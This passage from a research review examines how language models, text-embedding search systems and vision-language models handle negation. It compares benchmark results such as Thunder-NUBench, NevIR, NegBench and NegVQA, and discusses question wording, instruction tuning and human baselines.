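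This result is compatible with Truong and colleagues' finding that size didn't help, although Vrabcová and colleagues present the two as contradictory. Truong and colleagues compared sizes among models of up to 6.7 billion parameters without instruction tuning, and many of these models did no better than guessing. Size may help only once a model can do the task at all.

Comparing models' accuracy on questions with and without negation requires matched questions, because the two groups may otherwise differ in subject and difficulty. *KMMLU* (2024), a collection of Korean exam questions, reports that models do better on negated questions than on the rest. Google's Gemini Pro, for example, scored 55% on questions with negation and 49% on those without. But negated questions were more common in subjects that mostly test factual recall, and the mathematics section, the hardest for most models,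 had none.

In *Thunder-KoNUBench*, Jung, So and colleagues (2026) rewrote negated questions from KMMLU as affirmative ones and reduced the answer options to two. Models then lost their advantage on negated questions, averaging 62.8% on them and 64.6% on the affirmative versions.

The gap was larger with true-or-false questions about a passage. Negating the questions lowered average accuracy from 67.2% to 53.7%, and all 43 models did worse. If the models had ignored the negation, they would have averaged about 33%, so they must have taken it into account to some extent. Models developed in Korea did better than the others on both versions but had a slightly larger gap, 14.6 points compared with 12.6. The other models started with lower accuracy, so it had less room to fall, and they averaged 50% on the negated questions, no better than guessing.

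### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning could help by making a model better at the task it is given, or by making its answers depend more on "not". The results for Flan-T5 suggest that it does both. The model learned to separate true statements from false ones, a skill unrelated to negation, and "never" began to change its answers, though often in the wrong direction.

In Thunder-NUBench, a model picks the true negation of a sentence from four options. One sentence states that chromosome 2 is the second-largest human chromosome and spans more than 242 million base pairs. The right option denies that it is the second largest, while a typical wrong option uses "doesn't" to deny only its length. So and colleagues measured the following scores for base and tuned versions of the same models, which chose a letter after reading step-by-step instructions but no examples.

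| Model | Parameters | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 46.6% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 42.2% | 62.7% |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 57.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 34.2% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 48.3% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 58.5% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 66.8% | 61.9% |
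| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 73.6% | 72.0% |

Instruction tuning raised the scores of Llama, Gemma and Mistral by 8 to 21 points, but four of the five Qwen3 models did slightly worse after it. Qwen3's base versions may already have been trained on a lot of question-and-answer text, leaving less for tuning to add. Larger Qwen3 models did better with or without tuning.

Much of the benefit of size also depended on how the researchers tested the models. When the tuned Qwen3 models chose among the four sentences by letter, their scores rose from 46% at the smallest size to 76% at 32 billion parameters. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities that each model gave to the sentences, scores rose only from 41% to 51%. The sentences were the same in both tests, so the larger models must have been better at comparing options, whether or not they were also better at negation.

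Clearer instructions also raised scores substantially. GPT-4.1 mini scored 76% with a short definition of negation and 90% with step-by-step instructions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 77% to 87%. Some of their mistakes with the short definition probably happened because it didn't specify exactly what the test's creators counted as a negation.

People can have the same difficulty. Eleven people who read the step-by-step instructions averaged 78%, with scores from 58% to 96%. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 scored 94% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 92%. But on the Korean version of the test, Jung and colleagues found that ten people averaged 97.6%. English proficiency may explain part of the difference, since six of the eleven people in the English study were highly proficient speakers rather than native or dominant ones. Each person answered only 50 questions. Neither test has affirmative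 versions, so these scores can't show whether negation lowers accuracy more for people or for models.

*NegNLI-BR* (Westhelle and Moreira, 2026) provides evidence from Portuguese that tuning increases the effect of "not" itself. It compares base models with versions that had further training, both on negations that change whether one sentence follows from another and on negations that don't. It also measures how much each kind of negation changes the numbers inside a model, with neutral filler words as a control. Negations that affected the answer had a distinct effect, and further training generally made models more sensitive to them. Many of the recent models, including small ones, handled negation well.

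A stronger internal response to negation doesn't guarantee a right answer. Text-davinci-002 told negated questions from affirmative ones 95% of the time but answered only 56% of them correctly. Instruction tuning seems to improve both how well a model follows requests and how sensitive it is to negation, but the evidence for the first is stronger. Many of the gains appeared on tests where the untuned model was guessing or giving the same answer to everything, and InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 when it only had to complete a sentence.

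## Negated questions put to the models of 2025 and 2026

Models from 2025 and 2026 still get many questions containing "not" wrong, at least if the grader takes the questions literally. Results vary widely, even for a single model. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer to about 40% of negated factual questions as it had given to the original versions, but it answered all 480 questions correctly in a logic test using "not". A general inability to process "not" can't explain both results.

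### Factual questions with "not" added

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues published a test that adds "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing collections. For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?" and "What is by no means the capital of India?"

This produced 126,756 pairs of affirmative and negated questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models tested, also screened the pairs and rejected 17%, which left 105,048. Most of the rejected ones contained "never", because "never" can also refer to other times. A city that isn't the capital today may once have been, so "never the capital" excludes more than "not the capital".

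The last two columns of this table show the answer change rate, the share of correctly answered questions whose answer changed after negation.

| Source of the questions | Pairs | Example | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 37,426 | "What is not the capital of India?" | 55.3% | 66.3% |
| RippleEdits (facts to complete) | 14,150 | "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not" | 43.6% | 51.0% |
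| PhantomWiki (invented families) | 5,668 | "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" | 39.1% | 67.0% |
| SynthWorlds (invented facts) | 840 | "Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?" | 31.6% | 34.9% |
| GQA (images) | 15,912 | "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| PTR (images of objects and their parts) | 31,052 | "What is not the color of the sleep area of the bed?" | 57.1% | 68.6% |
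| Average of the six | | | 48.0% | 60.3% |

In the remaining cases, the models gave the same answer to both versions. That answer was right for the affirmative question, so it must be wrong for the negated one, taken literally. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore made errors on at least 40% of these negated questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna on at least 52%. The actual error rates may be higher, because a changed answer can also be wrong.

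The averages give SynthWorlds, the smallest and hardest source, as much weight as PopQA. Without SynthWorlds, the change rates would be 65% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 51% for GPT-5.6 Luna, better but still far from 100%.

Six models with downloadable weights had change rates between 28.9% (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) and 62.6% (Gemma 3 with 27 billion). Depending on the model, the eight models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases. Larger versions of Gemma 3 did better, with change rates of 39%, 47% and 63% from smallest to largest. The largest slightly outscored Claude Sonnet 5, although Claude had answered more of the original questions correctly. Their rates cover different questions, because each rate includes only the questions that the model first answered correctly.

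When the models changed an answer, between 87% and 98% of the new answers belonged to the same category as the old one. For example, a model that first named a city when asked about Spain would usually switch to another city.

The questions about invented families show that a lack of knowledge isn't the problem. Each invented world has 50 people, and only one is Vita Herrera's father-in-law. Picking a name at random would give a different answer from the original 98% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave a different answer only 39% of the time.

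The six downloadable models were more likely to repeat their original answer when the question was negated if they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this pattern varied by model. Models also favored certain answers to negated questions. For example, a model might often answer "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of some country, which is correct for Spain but wrong for France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and source that Yoon and colleagues could compare, models changed their answers less often when the original answer was also a favored one. In Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the change rate was 34% in those cases and 53% in the others. Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures to a mechanism that suppresses the original answer too weakly.

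### Whether a person would answer "Madrid"

No people took this test, so we can't calculate the difference in gaps. Three of the researchers checked 240 of the questions and, separately, 240 sets of answers from a Gemma model, but those checks only show that the screening and marking were fairly reliable. Yoon and colleagues also don't report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned before answering. That could matter a great deal, because Zhang and colleagues found that written reasoning greatly improved older models' answers to negated questions.

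The questions are strange. People mostly use "not" to deny something that somebody might believe, and it is hard to imagine why anyone would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" A person who received this question in a message might reasonably take the "not" for a slip and reply "Madrid". The screening did not filter out such questions, because GPT-5.6 Luna was instructed to judge grammar, "not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility".

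The link with confidence fits this explanation and the researchers' explanation equally well. The more familiar the affirmative question is, the more a negated version looks like a mistake, but a strongly supported answer is also harder to suppress.

The effect of favorite answers is harder to explain as a charitable reading, because a model that treated "not" as a typing error should repeat the original answer whether or not it was a favorite. About 95% of the changed answers from GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 passed the check for the right category, so few of them could have been the reply a puzzled person might give, such as "Do you mean what *is* the capital?"

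Some of the repetition probably occurs because the questions are odd, but this test can't show how much. Asking people the same questions would give a first estimate. If people also said "Madrid" 40% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5's result would be weak evidence of a weakness specific to models.

### Yes/no questions about what follows

In July 2026, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reported a test of 29 models on 14,320 short prompts. One prompt states that a man named Savir must be at a party, then asks whether it is true that he will probably be there. The right answer is yes, because something that must be so is also probable. Other prompts suggest an invalid inference, such as from "might" to "probably", and the right answer is no. Negating the question reverses the right answer in both cases.

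The researchers asked each question in five ways. These are the average scores of all the models:

| Affirmative wording | Accuracy | Negated wording | Accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it true that...?" | 71.0% | "Is it false that...?" | 58.4% | 12.6 points |
| "Is it correct that...?" | 69.9% | "Is it incorrect that...?" | 56.0% | 13.9 points |
| "Is it probable that...?" | 71.4% | "Is it not probable that...?" | 56.5% | 14.9 points |
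| "Is it valid to conclude that...?" | 67.6% | "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" | 48.8% | 18.8 points |
| "Does it follow that...?" | 67.7% | "Does it not follow that...?" | 29.2% | 38.5 points |

The averages include many small models that were barely doing the task. The smallest Qwen3 model answered "yes" to almost everything, so on affirmative questions it got 99.7% of the valid inferences right and 3% of the invalid ones. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance both when the right answer was "yes" and when it was "no". The researchers did not give the test to people. They turned off the models' written reasoning where they could, set it to the lowest level where they couldn't, and read only the first word of each answer.

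The wording "Does it not follow that...?" stands out because models scored only 29% with it, well below chance. Some of the strongest models dropped the most. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower with this wording than with the other negated wordings.

### What "yes" means after a negative question

Someone who asks "Isn't it raining?" usually thinks that it is, and "yes" confirms it, just as it would after "Is it raining?" But if the question is "Is it false that it is raining?", "yes" means that it isn't raining.

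"Does it not follow that Savir will probably be at the party?" is a stiff way of asking "Doesn't it follow...?" A lawyer who asks a witness this expects agreement, and a witness who answers "yes" accepts the conclusion. But the answer key is written as if the question meant "Is it false that...?", so "yes" counts as rejecting the conclusion.

The models' scores strongly suggest that they answered "Does it not follow that...?" in the ordinary way, as if it meant "Does it follow that...?" A model that gives the same reply to both questions will score 50% on the two combined, and the nine best models scored between 50% and 53%.

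The researchers recognized the ambiguity and added questions that differ only in how they express the negation, such as "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" The table below shows the scores for five models. We can calculate approximate affirmative scores from the published averages. The last column gives the scores the models would have received if "yes" had counted as accepting the conclusion.

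| Model | "correct" or "valid" | "incorrect" or "invalid" | "not correct" or "not valid" | "not" questions, ordinary reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 90% | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 88% | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | about 91% | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | about 95% | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
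| GPT-5.4 mini | about 74% | 63.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |

On the ordinary reading, four of the five models do at least as well with "not correct" as with "incorrect". The exception is the larger Gemma 4, whose answers fit neither reading well. It seems to have answered some questions on one reading and some on the other.

Another possible explanation is that models tend to agree with whoever is asking. A model that merely agreed would say "yes" as often to invalid inferences as to valid ones. We can calculate from its accuracy and its share of "yes" answers that Claude Opus 4.7 said "yes" to about 81% of valid inferences and 26% of invalid ones when the question contained "not correct" or "not valid", compared with 89% and 13% for affirmative questions of all kinds. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were about 96% and 54% with "not", and 99% and 35% without it. Both models were somewhat readier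 to agree when the question contained "not", Sonnet more so, but they mostly answered as if the question were affirmative.

Answering this way is normal English, so most of the 60-point drop shouldn't count as error. But a model that overlooked "not" would give the same answers as one that followed the convention.

The answers to "Is it not probable that...?" are some evidence that the models don't simply overlook the "not". A model that overlooked it would score 50% on this question and its affirmative version combined, but the larger Gemma 4 scored 88%, Claude Opus 4.7 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 74%. The models therefore took this "not" into account, and they usually took it literally. It isn't clear why they read "Is it not probable" literally but "Is it not correct" as a request for agreement. People might be just as inconsistent, but nobody has tested them on these questions.

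The questions with "incorrect" and "invalid" avoid the ambiguity, but they still lowered accuracy by about 4 points for the larger Gemma 4, 10 for Claude Opus 4.7, 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for the smaller Gemma 4. For people, the drop was 3 to 8 points in three timed experiments on simpler material. The tasks differ too much to subtract one result from the other, but a drop of 10 points without written reasoning is much closer to the human range than a drop of 60.

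### Exam questions and exceptions to rules

Exams often ask which option is *not* correct, and models seem to handle this well. Hoch, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing advanced large language models in otolaryngology board examinations*, tested 11 models from 2024 on 2,576 German questions for ear, nose and throat specialists. The models had to reply with letters only. GPT-4o got 60.0% of the negated questions right and 54.5% of the others, and GPT-4 got 58.4% and 51.5%. The three Gemini models also did slightly better on negated questions, though the differences could be due to chance.

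The negated and affirmative questions covered different facts, so this doesn't show that "not" helps. The format may explain the advantage. Some questions had several correct options and no partial credit, and GPT-4o got 32% of those right. It got 61% of the single-answer questions right, almost the same as its score on negated questions. "Which of these is not a symptom?" normally has a single answer, so if most of the negated questions were of that kind, "not" may have made no difference. A similar advantage on Korean exam questions disappeared when Jung and colleagues compared matched versions.

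Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) provide a closer comparison in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested 28 models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, on inferences from general rules that allow exceptions, such as "Adults have driving licenses". If Mary is an adult, we can reasonably infer that she has a license. If she doesn't have one, we can reasonably infer that she isn't an adult. Either conclusion could be wrong.

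The models accepted the affirmative and negated inferences almost equally often (80.5% and 80.3% of the time), but the right answer to both was "yes", and many models said "yes" too readily. When the researchers asked instead whether the conclusion followed with certainty, the right answer became "no", and average accuracy fell to 25% for the affirmative inference and 34% for the negated one.

Another group of questions avoids that problem. For example, given that birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and Tweety doesn't fly, can we infer that Tweety flies? A model that overlooked "doesn't" would answer yes, as models usually do when the last premise is left out. The 28 models averaged 87% on these questions, so they clearly took the negation into account.

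Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that models with overall scores above 90% generally handled negation well, and that weaker models had trouble with particular patterns rather than with negation in general. Versions of GPT-4o were exceptions among the stronger models, performing at or below chance on three kinds of inference involving negation. The researchers marked the answers against experts' judgments and didn't test people.

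Written reasoning lowered accuracy here, by an average of 11 points among models that scored above 75% without it. In the errors the researchers examined, models often treated "Birds fly" as "All birds fly", or required certainty when the question called only for a reasonable conclusion.

### Logic programs that define "not"

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, removed the uncertainty about what "not" means by telling models how to interpret it. Logicians have several interpretations, which differ when rules are circular. Suppose that Ann is on duty if Bob is not, and Bob is on duty if Ann is not. Either could be on duty, and the rules don't determine which. This invented example shows the answer to "Is Ann on duty?" under four interpretations.

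| Interpretation | How it works | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Accept what is true in at least one consistent arrangement | Yes |
| Skeptical | Accept only what is true in every consistent arrangement | No |
| Well-founded | Leave anything that depends on an unresolved circle undefined | Undefined |
| Negation as failure | Try to prove that Bob is on duty, and conclude that he isn't if the attempt fails | The search never ends |

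The test used 120 sets of rules. In a quarter of them, no circular dependency affected the answer. The rules were sentences such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", and a typical set required eight or more steps. Pairing each set with each of the four interpretations made 480 questions, and automatic solvers supplied the right answers.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got all 480 questions right. OpenAI's older o4-mini got 95% right overall, but only 81% under the well-founded interpretation. It would correctly work out that a circle was undefined, but then treat "undefined" as "false". Three older models with downloadable weights scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the interpretation. A newer one, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, scored between 78% and 100% on a separate set of questions.

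A model can be right by accident in this kind of test. Some circles have no consistent arrangement, and then the skeptical answer is "yes" because the claim that every arrangement contains Ann is true when there are no arrangements. A model that didn't notice the circle could also answer "yes". Bao and colleagues therefore used a program to check the written steps as well. It could check 219 of Claude Sonnet 5's answers and 262 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and found no steps that contradicted the solvers. Of the correct answers by Llama 3 that it could check, 39% contained a contradiction.

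The two strongest models were also consistent when the researchers reordered the rules. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in about 1% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, while the three older downloadable models changed theirs in 54% to 67%.

These perfect scores are for artificial rules of one fixed size, and there are no human scores for comparison. They do show that a current model can handle "not" correctly through a long chain of steps when it interprets the word as intended.

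Bao and colleagues also presented the rules without saying how to interpret "not". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers to all 120 sets. They gave a definite answer only if at least one arrangement was consistent with the rules and all consistent arrangements led to the same answer. This policy is sensible, though it doesn't exactly match any of the four interpretations. A model's answer can therefore differ from the answer key because the model interpreted an ambiguous question differently, not because it overlooked a word.

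### Low scores on long scientific texts

A low score on a test that includes negation may have little to do with negation. In *SciTrek*, Li, Gurung and colleagues (2025) asked models about collections of complete scientific articles. One question was how many of the articles appear in the others' reference lists but "do not cite any other articles" themselves. To answer it, a model has to find every article's reference list, work out which articles cite which, and count the ones that meet both conditions.

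With about 128,000 tokens of text, the best model, o4-mini, answered 46.5% of the questions correctly. When short tables of the relevant facts replaced the articles, its score rose to 87.8%. The questions were the same, including the ones with "not", so the length of the text must account for much of the difficulty.

| Model | Reasoned first | Full articles | Short tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Yes | 46.5% | 87.8% |
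| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters, thinking version | Yes | 42.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 26.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 11.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters, instruction version | No | 3.2% | 21.2% |

Reasoning also made a large difference. The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but the one that reasoned before answering scored 39 points higher on the full articles and 65 points higher on the tables.

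Li and colleagues report that all the models struggled with negation. They examined 60 questions that every model had failed and listed negation as one of four recurring problems, along with inventing facts, using the wrong format and replying that no answer existed. But a sample of only failures can't show whether models fail negated questions more often than others. We would also need to know how many negated questions the models got right.

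People had some trouble with these questions too, even with the tables. Li and colleagues gave each of 120 questions to three people, and at least two of the three agreed with the official answer on 83% of the questions. The figure fell to 74% for questions about relationships between articles, which include the example above. The researchers found that three of the 19 questions in that group were ambiguous.

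### Why the results differ

Newer models do better on logic programs, but age doesn't explain why some results are good and others bad. Claude Sonnet 5 has results of both kinds, and the models from 2024 lost little or no accuracy on exam questions.

Written reasoning explains part of the difference. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote out their steps in the logic test, while the models in the probability test mostly had to answer at once. But the models that took the medical exam also answered at once, with only a letter. On rules with exceptions, reasoning before answering lowered scores. So reasoning isn't always necessary and doesn't always help. It probably helps most when a question takes many steps.

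How clearly the question shows the role of "not" seems to matter more. The logic test defined the word. A multiple-choice exam question can make the negation hard to miss even without a definition. For example, a question might ask which of Madrid, Paris, Rome and Barcelona is *not* a capital. A model that overlooked "not" would find three right answers where only one is allowed. "What is not the capital of Spain?" gives no such warning, because it still has exactly one, well-known answer if "not" is ignored. The same is true of the NeQA question about beagles, which offered only "dog" and "pigeon".

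"Does it not follow that...?" is unclear in another way. The models' usual reply fits what an English speaker would normally mean by the question, but not the reading on which the answer key is based.

Current instruction-tuned models therefore still have a weakness with negation, but a narrower one than BERT's. They can apply "not" through many steps of logic, yet they often give the familiar answer when a negated question closely resembles a familiar affirmative one. To find out how many of these errors come from misreading the "not" as a mistake, researchers could repeat the test by Yoon and colleagues with a note that every "not" is deliberate. If a model still answered "Madrid", it would not be because the question looked like a mistake.

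## Search and image matching with negated queries

A search for "hotels without a pool" can return mostly hotels with pools. Many search systems convert the query and each document separately into lists of numbers, called vectors, and return the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Chatbots often use such systems to find documents before answering, so a chatbot that handles "without" correctly may still receive the wrong hotels.

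### How shared words outweigh "without"

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a query vector *q* and a document vector *d*,

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

The top part multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom part is the product of the vectors' lengths. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The vectors in this invented example have four numbers that each correspond to a word, but real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers that don't correspond neatly to words.

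| Text | Hotel | Pool | Garden | Negation | Similarity to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "hotel without a pool" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "Hotel with a pool" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| "Hotel with a garden and no pool" | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.91 |
| "Hotel with a garden" | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |

The hotel with a pool ranks first because its description shares "hotel" and "pool" with the query, and the missing negation lowers its score by only 0.03. The second hotel's description matches the negation, but mentioning a garden lowers its score by more than that. The third hotel probably has no pool either, but it ranks last because its description doesn't mention a pool.

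A query's vector has to record what the negation applies to, as well as the negation itself. A larger number for negation wouldn't solve the problem, because "hotel with a pool, no pets" and "hotel with pets, no pool" would get the same number. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that vectors for searching sound recordings are poor at recording what a negation applies to. They record which sounds a query mentions better than which one it excludes.

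Models that turn text into vectors can place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. In eight of nine models the negation was closer to the original sentence, and in the ninth the two were equally close. This example is worse than average. Across many sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time.

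*E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) measured how often search results include material that the query excluded. It used 3,452 queries such as "location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport". Four vector models ranked the right document in the top five about 94% of the time, but they also ranked the document about the excluded subject in the top five 73% to 89% of the time.

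Their remedy is to search for the excluded term separately and subtract the result:

new score = similarity to the query − β × similarity to the excluded term

With β at 0.3, the excluded document appeared in the top five only 39% to 54% of the time, while the right one still appeared at least 93% of the time. In the hotel example, setting β to 1 moves the hotel with only a garden into first place, with a score of 0.57. But the hotel that advertises "no pool" drops to 0.28, barely above the hotel with a pool at 0.27. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of error in real searches, where the penalty also pushed down good documents that mentioned the excluded subject in passing.

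### NevIR: two passages and two queries

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tests document search with 2,556 pairs of CondaQA passages that differ mainly in a negation. In one passage of a pair, steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", and in the other it did so throughout both countries. Paid workers wrote one query for each passage. For this pair, they wrote "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?" and the matching question without "not".

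A system gets credit only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, so guessing scores 25%. A system that favors the same passage both times scores zero, which is why many systems do worse than chance. *Reproducing NevIR* (Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and added newer models.

| Type of system | What it compares | Models tested in 2023 | Models added in 2025 |
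|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 2% | – |
| Single-vector | One vector per text | 7–11% | 7–39% |
| ColBERT | One vector per word or piece of a word | 13–20% | – |
| Cross-encoder | Query and passage, read together | 22–51% | 32–65% |
| Large language model | Query and both passages, read together | – | 11–77% |

TF-IDF was bound to fail, because the workers weren't allowed to use words that appeared in only one of the passages. Among the other systems, those that read the texts together generally did better. Size and training mattered too. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, scored highest at 77%. GPT-4o scored 70% and Llama 3.1 scored 30%.

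Reading every document together with the query is too slow for a large collection, so search engines use vectors or shared words to make a short list and a slower model to reorder it. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, tested this arrangement on NevIR's passages. The first search, which combined vectors with word matching, found the right subject but barely separated the right passage from its near-copy, with average ranks of 4.0 and 4.2. It ranked the right passage higher for both queries in only 11% of pairs. Reordering the top 20 results raised this to 43% with a cross-encoder and 59% with Qwen3, a language model with 14 billion parameters.

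Qwen3 graded each passage from 0 to 4 without seeing the others. When the two passages' grades differed, the right one had the higher grade 92% of the time. But in 27% of cases both got the same grade, usually the highest, and they stayed in the order from the first search. Most of the remaining errors came from these ties.

NevIR has a very small human baseline. Three people each ranked the passages for ten pairs and made no mistakes. Ten pairs are too few to show that people would score 100% on the whole test. Even if a quarter of all pairs were too hard or unclear for people, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

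Some pairs are unclear. When Bian and colleagues had people review 76 of the queries, the reviewers judged the two passages equally good for 19 and couldn't decide on four more. In the nickel pair, for example, the first passage also answers the question of which countries replaced nickel, since it implies that every country except the United States and Canada did. People's true score is therefore probably below 100%, and o3-mini may be closer to it than the published figures suggest.

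The older single-vector models, at 7% to 11%, almost certainly score far below people, but this doesn't show how much of the difference is due to negation. Van den Elsen and colleagues point out that NevIR has no baseline for how well the models handle such passages in general. As with CondaQA, the models may overlook small edits of any kind.

### CLIP and pictures that match "no dog"

OpenAI's CLIP applies the same method to pictures. It converts pictures and captions into vectors, and its training makes each picture's vector similar to its caption's. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found that CLIP ranked pictures in almost the same order for "a dog" as for "no dog", and likewise for other objects (average correlation 0.94). Given "no dog", it should rank a picture without a dog above one with a dog, but it did so in only 11% of comparisons.

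Some researchers argue that no single vector can represent "no dog" properly. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) offers a proof for an idealized case. To be as unlike dogs and as close to everything else as possible, "no dog" must point in exactly the opposite direction from "dog", and "no cat" must point opposite to "cat". But reversing both vectors leaves their similarity unchanged:

(−dog) · (−cat) = dog · cat

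"No dog" and "no cat" would then be as different as dogs and cats, although most pictures fit both descriptions.

The proof doesn't rule out useful rankings. When Alshehri and colleagues scored each picture for the object's presence and subtracted that score from 1, pictures without the object ranked higher in 89% of comparisons. Reversing the object's vector would produce the same order. For a simple exclusion, the main problem is the vector CLIP produces for "no dog", not a limit on what one vector can do.

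### NegBench

The largest test of such models is NegBench, which Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues introduced in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* in 2025. Its 79,000 examples cover 18 task variations and include photographs, videos and medical images. In one task, a model searches for a picture that fits a caption such as "a beach with no people". In the other, it picks the correct description of a picture from four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

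Most CLIP-type models scored near 25% on the multiple-choice questions, and the best result was 39%. On one collection of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description was affirmative and 3% when it was negated. The second figure is far below chance because the similarity measure favors descriptions that name something in the picture. For a picture of a dog, the false description "This image does not include a dog" scores higher than the true one, "This image does not include a cat". Larger versions of CLIP did no better, and two models designed for medical images lost 16 and 33 points when the questions included negation.

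The researchers then trained models on tens of millions of generated captions, many with negation. They report gains of 10 points in recall, the share of searches that find the right picture in the top five, and 28 points in multiple-choice accuracy. The two gains come from different models, and negated captions account for only part of each:

- CLIP's recall rose from 48.0% to 57.8%. Training on the original captions, without the added negation, had already raised it to 54.5%.
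- The multiple-choice accuracy of NegCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on word order, rose from 28.6% to 56.2%. Negated captions alone brought it to 40.4%, and the rest of the gain came after adding practice on multiple-choice questions like those in the test.

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that the search task marks many good answers wrong. Several pictures may show an empty kitchen "with no person in sight", but only one counts as correct. They had another model judge whether the top-ranked picture fitted the caption and lacked the excluded object. By that measure, CLIP succeeded 40.3% of the time, and a version trained on NegBench's captions succeeded 43.8% of the time.

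Their figures also suggest that the search task is a weak test of negation. CLIP's top picture fitted the rest of the caption 47.2% of the time, and in about 85% of those cases the excluded object was missing. CLIP mostly ignores "no", and most pictures lack most objects, so many of these successes must be luck.

The results from 2026 differ sharply by type of model. SigLIP 2, a newer model that works like CLIP, scored 27% on NegBench's multiple-choice questions about one set of photographs, and 65% when Alshehri and colleagues handled the negation separately. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports that a new training method raised the scores of three other CLIP-type models from 26–35% to 36–41%. Language models that process the picture and text together do much better. In *Explicit Logic Channel for Validation and Enhancement of MLLMs on Zero-Shot Tasks* (2026), InternVL3 scored 93% and 95% on two sets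 of photographs, and Qwen3-VL scored 78% and 84%. These models are also far larger than CLIP, so their size may explain part of the difference.

NegBench's main results compare models with chance rather than with people, so they can't show whether negation harms models more.

### NegVQA and its human baseline

*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison with people. The researchers used GPT-4o to add negation to questions about pictures, producing 7,379 two-option questions such as "Who did not write this book?" They tested 20 models from seven families, all able to process a picture and a question together. Accuracy was on average 29.7 points lower on the negated questions than on the affirmative ones.

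Zhang and colleagues see a hint of the U-shaped trend with model size that some of them had earlier found in text-only models. This table shows the six families with complete average scores.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Accuracy on negated questions, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Cambrian | 8, 13, 34 | 55.7%, 50.3%, 59.9% |
| Molmo | 1, 7, 7, 72 | 32.2%, 38.6%, 55.3%, 74.5% |
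| Qwen2-VL | 2, 7, 72 | 53.4%, 57.2%, 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 1.3, 7 | 37.2%, 41.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 7, 13 | 28.9%, 35.2% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 7, 13 | 47.9%, 40.3% |

Only Cambrian shows a U-shape here. Four families improved with size, and LLaVA got worse. The two 7-billion-parameter versions of Molmo differ by almost 17 points, so size is not the only factor.

The researchers answered 100 of the negated questions themselves and got 89% right. They didn't answer the affirmative versions, but even with a perfect score on those, the gap between their affirmative and negated accuracy would be only 11 points. The average model's gap was at least 18.7 points larger than theirs. Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, a gap at least 8.5 points larger than theirs, and the largest Molmo's gap was at least 2 points larger.

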